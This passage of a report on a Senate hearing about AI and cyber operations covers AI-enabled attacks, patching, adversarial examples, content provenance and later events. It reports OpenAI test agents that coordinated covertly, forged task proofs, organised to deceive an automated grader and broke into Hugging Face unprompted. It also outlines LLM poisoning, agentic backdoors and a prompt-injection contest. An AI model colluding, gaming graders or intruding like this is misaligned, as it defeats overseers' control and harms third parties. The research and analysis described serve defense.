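Kelly also asked Lohn whether AI was any closer to finding flaws in software and then patching or exploiting them. A 2020 RAND study that Lohn contributed to had found that machines could not yet match experienced people at this. "We are somewhat closer," Lohn said, and he proposed reviving the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 DARPA contest in which fully automated systems had to protect themselves while breaking into one another. The winner, from Carnegie Mellon University, played against some of the world's best human teams the next day and finished last, though at times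 it outscored some of them. The systems in the contest relied more on hand-written rules than on machine learning.

DARPA had not repeated the contest, while China had held at least seven of its own. Lohn thought tens of millions of dollars would pay for a revival. In 2023, DARPA launched a successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, with nearly $30 million in prizes. In the August 2025 final, the competing systems searched widely used open-source software in which the organizers had planted flaws. They found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. The average task cost about $152. The new contest rewarded repair instead of attacks on rival systems, which fit Lohn's view that defense offered the biggest gains.

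Lohn told Kelly that even after a patch was available, companies were slow to install it because it might break their systems or force them offline. Attack code, by contrast, could spread almost automatically through shared hacking tools. He warned that if AI sped up the discovery of flaws but not the installation of patches, the world could end up "flooded with vulnerabilities" that people knew how to fix but had not fixed.

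### Pipelines, missiles and a digital Geneva Convention

Manchin asked why the United States could not prevent the attack on Colonial Pipeline. In May 2021 a criminal group linked to Russia attacked the company with ransomware, and the company shut down a major fuel supply to the East Coast for several days. The intruders did not need AI, because they had a stolen password for an account that required no second proof of identity. The basic precautions on Horvitz's defensive list would have closed that gap.

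Horvitz used the case to "play red team" and imagine a worse one. He said an adversary could use AI to plan a sequence of attacks across many systems, improve the plan and then carry it out. He modeled this on the war in Ukraine, where he said Microsoft had seen cyberattacks coordinated with physical ones. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, he describes an announcement complaining of disinformation, then an attack that locked staff at a Kyiv broadcaster out of computers, and then missiles hitting the station.

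Horvitz called this "planful and deliberate" but cited no orders or other evidence of joint planning beyond the sequence of events. He also did not suggest that Russia had used AI to coordinate the strikes. The example shows why an attacker might want to combine weapons, but it provides little evidence about whether AI would make this easier.

In the same exchange, the speaker, very probably Horvitz, raised a "digital Geneva Convention", but only as a question. Horvitz's written recommendations did not include one. Lohn said only that the United States might need to tell other countries which acts were unacceptable. UN member states had already endorsed a voluntary norm in 2015 against damaging one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime, so the harder problem was enforcement, which the witnesses did not discuss. A treaty between states would also do little about criminals like those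 who attacked Colonial Pipeline unless governments agreed to pursue them.

### Four recommendations

Horvitz made four written recommendations on AI-powered attacks:

1. Raise awareness of the threat at the DoD and other federal agencies, and of ways to detect and stop new forms of automation.
2. Have the DoD work closely with the cybersecurity community, taking part in research and competitions on AI-enhanced attacks.
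3. Increase research funding, consider federally funded centers of excellence in cybersecurity, and give DARPA the money that the NSCAI had recommended for AI-enabled defense.
4. Formalize the networks through which different sectors share news of technologies and attacks, and make them more efficient.

The AI Cyber Challenge is a good example of what the second recommendation called for. Together, the recommendations would help the government learn about attacks, but they do not include having AI developers test their models for offensive uses before release, which Horvitz said Microsoft had done with Copilot. They also do not address the slow installation of patches, which Lohn considered the main weakness. In his written testimony, Horvitz mentioned patching only among his basic precautions, but at the hearing he also called for a system that sends out updates quickly.

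### Attackers adopt AI

By late 2025, information about real attacks was no longer scarce. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. In November, it reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used the same product against about 30 organizations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work in the Chinese campaign, with people approving the main steps. The AI also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

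These cases support Horvitz's forecast that AI would increase the scale and speed of attacks. They fit less well with his expectation that sophisticated groups would lead and others would follow, because an ordinary criminal and a state-backed group used the same commercial product within months of each other.

By November 2026, Google was reporting that hackers were "moving beyond basic prompting" (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press). Hackers were using language models and agents to work out which flaws security patches fixed and then exploit those flaws. This makes Lohn's concern about slow patching more serious, since a new patch can help attackers break into systems whose owners have not yet installed it.

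### The rush to patch

Defenders were also using AI to find flaws. In autumn 2026, AI helped researchers discover serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used for websites worldwide, and a bug in Java, which many large companies depend on. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

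Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages that month. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed patching for the NSA outage, saying that some systems had "not come back up" after work prompted by the PHP alert. There is weaker evidence that patching caused the others. Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI had not caused it. The government saw no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them, but security experts told The Straits Times that the surge in patching was probably a major factor.

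Lohn had warned that it would be dangerous if organizations did not get better at installing patches, and he said they hesitated partly because patches can break systems. The NSA outage shows that this risk was real. Organizations now have to choose between leaving a known flaw open and installing an emergency patch with too little testing. Setting priorities can help, since attackers are known to have exploited only 1,363, or about 1.4 percent, of the 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws that the security firm VulnCheck counted in 2026. But that figure leaves out undetected attacks, and the share could rise as AI makes flaws easier to exploit.

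Experts disagreed about whether AI was helping attackers or defenders more. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI was better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought it was a more "valuable friend" to defenders because it let companies find ten times as many flaws. Both could be right if companies cannot repair flaws as fast as they find them.

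### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any person telling them to. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. According to the software developer Willison (2026), it had turned off the safeguards on an unreleased model for the test.

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. Some had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. While looking for ways to cheat, agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software repository. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages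 and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret string of data as proof that it had broken into its target. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce these strings without breaking in. They expected an automated grader to read their records and disqualify them for cheating, so they organized large projects to deceive it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

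The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. Willison had written in July that the aim was to steal the test's answers, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. As far as METR knew, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to evade, so the agents could have cheated successfully with the strings they already had. In their written reasoning, the agents also identified the attack as outside their assigned tasks.

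METR's account has limits. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 long records to examine and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR said were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR said the report discloses any removals important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The inquiry did not cover the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

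For each kind of offensive AI he described, Horvitz assumed that a person had chosen a victim and was using AI to reach it. In the Hugging Face break-in, people had designed a hacking test and removed safeguards, but none of them had chosen the victim. A treaty or a threat of retaliation could not have deterred the agents. Better isolation and monitoring at OpenAI might have stopped them, but Horvitz did not ask developers for either in his four recommendations. In 2025, 16 months before the break-in, Mitre came closer to anticipating it when he warned the subcommittee that an advanced AI might "break out of the box" and act independently in cyberspace. He was describing a hypothetical future system with at least human-level intelligence.

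Human attackers could deliberately use the same methods. OpenAI warned in its technical report on the incident that they might adopt "autonomous offensive agent collectives." Manchin said the SolarWinds hackers had compromised more networks than they had the people to exploit. A group with hundreds of cooperating agents would no longer face that limit.

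## Protecting AI systems and verifying genuine media

An AI system that looks for intruders or helps plan an operation is also software that an enemy can attack. In his written statement, Horvitz said protecting AI systems from such attacks had been "largely an afterthought." He wanted the DoD to secure these systems and prepare for fabricated media that could mislead the systems' users.

### Ways to attack an AI system

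Horvitz began with the supply chain, meaning the code, data and ready-made models that developers get from others. In 2021 a popular platform for building neural networks, which his footnote identifies as Google's TensorFlow, had 201 traditional security flaws. Developers rarely tracked changes to training data as carefully as changes to code. Researchers at New York University had found that most AI frameworks in a popular online repository did not check whether anyone had tampered with a model, though ordinary software had used such checks for well over a decade.

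He then described four kinds of adversarial AI:

| Attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Alters an input so that the system misreads it |
| Data poisoning | Plants false or biased examples in the training data |
| Model stealing | Learns the details of a private model, often by sending it many queries |
| Model inversion | Reconstructs private training data from the model |

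Some attacks on AI need very little skill. Horvitz described a group, allegedly within the Chinese government, that added random characters to the end of propaganda tweets so that Twitter's spam filter would treat each one as new. The security firm Skylight added harmless code from a game to the WannaCry ransomware, and an antivirus filter based on machine learning classified it as safe. Horvitz wanted the DoD to make more use of this general kind of defense.

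### How a panda becomes a gibbon

Horvitz's best-known example came from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The researchers took a photograph that a neural network had identified as a panda with 58 percent confidence and changed each color value by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. People could see no difference, but the network now identified the animal as a gibbon with 99 percent confidence. At the hearing, Horvitz described a similar experiment in which an AI system misread an altered stop sign as a yield sign.

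Such tiny changes matter because they add up. A linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds of machine learning model, multiplies each input by a number called a weight and adds the results to get a score:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

An attacker who knows the weights can raise every input with a positive weight and lower every input with a negative one, so that each change increases the score. If each of *n* inputs changes by *ε* and the average size of a weight is *m*, the score increases by *ε* × *m* × *n*.

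A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels gives a classifier 10,000 inputs. If the average weight size is 0.01, changing each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.0. If the classifier reports a stop sign whenever the score is above zero, a picture that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the classifier no longer reports the sign. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.01.

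Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave enough like linear models for the same method to work. The researchers also found that examples made to fool one network often fooled another. An attacker who cannot see inside a military system could therefore practice on a stolen or homemade copy.

The panda and stop-sign experiments altered digital images. To fool a drone's camera, an attacker would usually have to alter a real object, and the alteration would have to work at different distances and angles and in different light. Lohn wrote that it was "not clear yet how susceptible these systems are in the real world." He knew of few public cases outside laboratories, but expected attacks once AI proved useful on the battlefield.

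Horvitz was more alarmed. He quoted the NSCAI's statement that the threat "is not hypothetical" and said Microsoft's security team had seen attacks on AI increase over five years, though he gave no numbers. Moore told the senators that poisoning had sounded like science fiction five years earlier, "but it has happened to me," referring to attacks on Google's systems. Both companies could see incidents that Lohn could not, but neither Horvitz nor Moore gave enough detail for the senators to judge how common or damaging those incidents were.

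### Were defenders ready?

Horvitz's main evidence that organizations were not prepared to protect their AI systems was a 2020 Microsoft study by Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The researchers interviewed AI developers and security staff at 28 organizations. Of the 25 organizations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 of 28, which does not match its table. Only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic" compared with phishing and ordinary malware.

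The sample was small, included no startups and came mostly from the United States and Europe. But 22 of the organizations worked in fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity, where one would expect above-average preparation. The study provides little evidence about the DoD, because only four government bodies took part and three of those did not satisfactorily answer the question about tools.

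Horvitz offered some evidence of a military weakness, citing Ryan Fedasiuk, a researcher at Lohn's center, who had found Chinese officers describing data integrity as the "Achilles' heel" of the DoD's plan to link sensors and commanders across all the armed forces. Moore strongly supported the same plan because it would bring scattered data together. Pooling data makes AI more useful, but it also gives anyone trying to poison the data a more valuable target.

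### Defenses and seven recommendations

The most direct defense against adversarial examples is to include them in training, with the correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a network that classified handwritten digits. Its error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4 percent to 17.9 percent, and its accuracy on ordinary digits improved slightly. But its average confidence on the adversarial examples it still misclassified was 81.4 percent, so users could not rely on low confidence to identify errors.

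Horvitz also listed checking inputs for signs of an attack and changing the training objective so that small alterations to an input affect the model less. He called this work promising but said the problem persisted because there are so many possible inputs. Even if an attacker could only raise or lower each pixel of the 10,000-pixel picture by one fixed step, there would be 2^10,000 possible patterns. Defenders cannot train a model on all of them, and a single pattern that works is enough for an attack.

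Integrity checks can detect tampering with datasets and models. A developer computes a hash of the file and signs it, and anyone who uses the file later can confirm that it has not changed. This would detect a model swapped on a server, but not data poisoned before the developer signed it.

Horvitz made seven recommendations:

1. Secure the supply chains of federal AI systems, with integrity checks on data, programs, libraries and platforms.
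2. Require security reviews of AI engineering projects at the DoD and other federal agencies.
3. Bring AI developers and cybersecurity teams together to set best practices and review programs.
4. Raise awareness of adversarial AI at the DoD.
5. Use machine learning algorithms that are robust against adversarial examples.
6. Train cybersecurity and AI staff in the weaknesses of AI systems and ways to reduce them.
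7. Fund research on trustworthy, robust and secure AI.

These cover the attacks he described fairly well. They do not specify how resistant a system should be before the DoD uses it, which matters because Horvitz did not expect any defense to be complete.

### Poisoned language models

Lohn had warned that "surprisingly few" dishonest volunteers or low-paid online workers could corrupt a dataset. Later research on language models, which learn from vast amounts of public web text, supports his warning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size,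 even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. In this experiment, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Gibberish is a fairly mild harm, though, and in a related test, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect.

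In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1 percent of the text used in the first stage of their models' training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. When a trigger appeared, the agents issued a command that would have run an attacker's program. With an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 tries on about 93 percent of the test requests, compared with 52 percent for the middle-sized model and 13 percent for the smallest. A rare string of characters was a much less effective trigger.

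These were small models, and the main experiment used far more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues needed. But some attacks still succeeded when Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 0.0005 percent, about the same amount of text as the 250 documents. The poisoned agents also did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger. A DoD office that bought such a model could confirm that the file was exactly what the supplier shipped, test it, and still miss the poisoning.

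### Hidden instructions

Horvitz's four kinds of adversarial AI did not include indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file and an AI agent follows them as though they came from its user. This attack has become a major concern since AI systems began to act on what they read. The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, four months after the hearing.

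*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest to attack 13 models. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to check for urgent emails, and a hidden instruction told it to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Attackers generally had to make the agent take the harmful action without revealing it in its final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

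The contest gave attackers more information than they would usually have, such as the agent's conversation so far, so its success rates are not estimates of how often real attacks succeed. Even a low rate is only limited reassurance when an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be about 63 percent.

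The risk also applies to cyber defense, because defensive agents have to read files and records that attackers may have written. The US Army's Project Griffin aims to build agents that read data from its network sensors and act against intruders automatically. In *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, Harper (2026) reports that an Army official worried that vulnerable agents would make matters worse: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed."

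### New rules for military AI

Section 1554, passed in 2022, dealt with the weaknesses of AI used in cyber operations. Congress extended the requirement to AI across the DoD in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025. It gave the department 180 days to adopt a security policy for its AI systems. The policy must cover their whole life cycle, set standards for testing and monitoring, and include training in weaknesses specific to AI. These requirements closely resemble Horvitz's recommendations, although many other people had made similar proposals by then.

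The section names several threats, including prompt injection, supply chain attacks and model extraction (also called model stealing). It does not name data poisoning or adversarial examples, though its list is not exhaustive. The section also required a report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on gaps in the DoD's defenses and the risks of AI software that staff use without permission.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for the AI that the DoD buys, and U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) gives the department a year to add AI-related threats to its cybersecurity training. According to Vincent's *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (2026), a senior official described AI in November 2026 as a "fundamental requirement" in training cybersecurity staff. Lawfare considered AI security one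 of the safety issues on which Congress and the Pentagon appeared to agree.

Lawmakers proposed further measures in 2026. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a program for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in the DoD's AI. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors. Regular reports would help show how often attacks on AI succeed outside the laboratory, a question Lohn could not answer in 2022.

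### Deepfakes and the liar's dividend

Fake video can mislead even a well-protected AI system or a careful commander. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, Blackburn asked how AI could help against hostile activity such as "malign influence campaigns." In reply, Horvitz predicted that neither people nor AI would be able to tell a deepfake from a recording of a real event. Lohn added that his own study had found AI-written text could shift Americans' opinions on the withdrawal from Afghanistan in either direction.

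In his written testimony, Horvitz cited a fake video from early in the war in Ukraine in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy seemed to call for surrender. He also described the "liar's dividend," the benefit liars get from public awareness of deepfakes, which lets them dismiss genuine evidence, such as pictures of atrocities, as fake. Better deepfake detectors would not fully solve this problem, because an honest witness needs a way to show that a recording is real.

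Horvitz expected impostors to appear in live video meetings. In early 2024, Hong Kong police described a fraud in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with what looked like colleagues. The police believed the criminals had prepared the footage in advance, so the fraud probably did not involve the interactive impostors Horvitz had predicted.

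### How content provenance works

Horvitz's answer was to certify genuine media instead of trying to spot every fake. He called this "glass-to-glass" certification, from the glass of the camera lens to the glass of the viewer's screen. His team at Microsoft had helped to develop the method, and the company had helped to found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which published a technical standard in January 2022. The process has three main steps:

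1. The camera computes a hash of the picture and signs it with a private key, a secret number stored in the device. It attaches the signature to the file, along with details such as the time and the type of camera.
2. When someone edits the picture, the editing software records the changes, computes a new hash and signs a new record that refers to the previous one.
3. The viewer's software computes the hash again and compares it with the signed one. It uses a matching public key to check the signature, and a digital certificate to check whom the key belongs to.

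A forger could alter the picture and compute a matching hash, but could not sign it as the original camera without the private key.

The simplest way to defeat the system is to remove the record, which happens whenever someone takes a screenshot and often when a website processes an upload. The vast majority of pictures never had a record, so viewers cannot treat a missing one as a sign of forgery without rejecting most genuine media.

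Someone who steals a signing key can use it to sign forgeries, and a flawed camera can sign them even when its key is secure. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that one of its cameras would sign an image it had not taken. Even a perfect system proves only where a file came from and how it changed. A camera that works correctly will still sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a deepfake playing on a screen.

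### Microsoft's later view

According to Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026), Horvitz led a Microsoft study which found that no single technology could reliably distinguish AI-generated media from authentic media. The study, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, 2026), examined C2PA records, invisible watermarks, and "soft hashes". An invisible watermark hides a signal in the picture or sound itself, and a soft hash matches a file to similar ones in a database, much as fuzzy hashing matches malware.

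The team modeled 60 combinations of these methods under realistic attacks, and only 20 gave what it called high-confidence authentication, The Decoder reported. Each of the 20 needed either a valid C2PA record that matched the file or a watermark pointing to such a record stored elsewhere. The watermark helps when a website strips the record from the file. Some of the combinations will be much more common than others, so 20 out of 60 is not the rate at which authentication works. Microsoft recommended that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave weaker clues to forensic specialists.

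Horvitz's testimony called provenance promising and did not discuss how it could fail. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a post he co-wrote, describes the aim as helping viewers verify the source and history of what they see. Microsoft still supports the C2PA standard.

### Five recommendations and slow adoption

Horvitz's written statement ended with five recommendations on information operations:

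1. Pass the Deepfake Task Force Act.
2. Promote provenance for news and communications in both defense and civilian life.
3. Adopt provenance standards at the DoD and other federal agencies, starting where fabricated content would do the most damage.
4. Review how fabricated media and signals could disrupt the DoD's planning, decisions and coordination.
5. Fund research on detecting AI-enabled influence campaigns, tracing their sources and disrupting them.

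The first was the easiest to carry out, but Congress did not pass the bill, S. 2559, which would have set up a national task force on deepfakes and digital provenance. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2023.

Companies have made more progress. Leica released the first camera with built-in C2PA signing in 2023, and in 2025 Google began signing every photograph taken with the camera app on its Pixel 10 phones. OpenAI attaches C2PA records to the images its models generate. Websites have been slower to show these records to the public. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and they had to open the description to see the note.

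The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 required the DoD to teach provenance methods at its school for public affairs staff and to run a pilot project on its official photographs and videos. In January 2025 the NSA, a DoD agency, joined agencies from Australia, Canada and Britain in recommending the C2PA approach, while warning that it would not solve the problem alone. Horvitz had asked for much more, including protection for the DoD's signals and internal communications.

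Signing also carries a risk for the armed forces and for people who send them evidence, because C2PA signatures rely on certificates that can reveal who signed a file. A soldier or a witness in occupied territory may need to stay anonymous. Microsoft has released a prototype that aims to let people prove a recording is authentic without revealing their identity.
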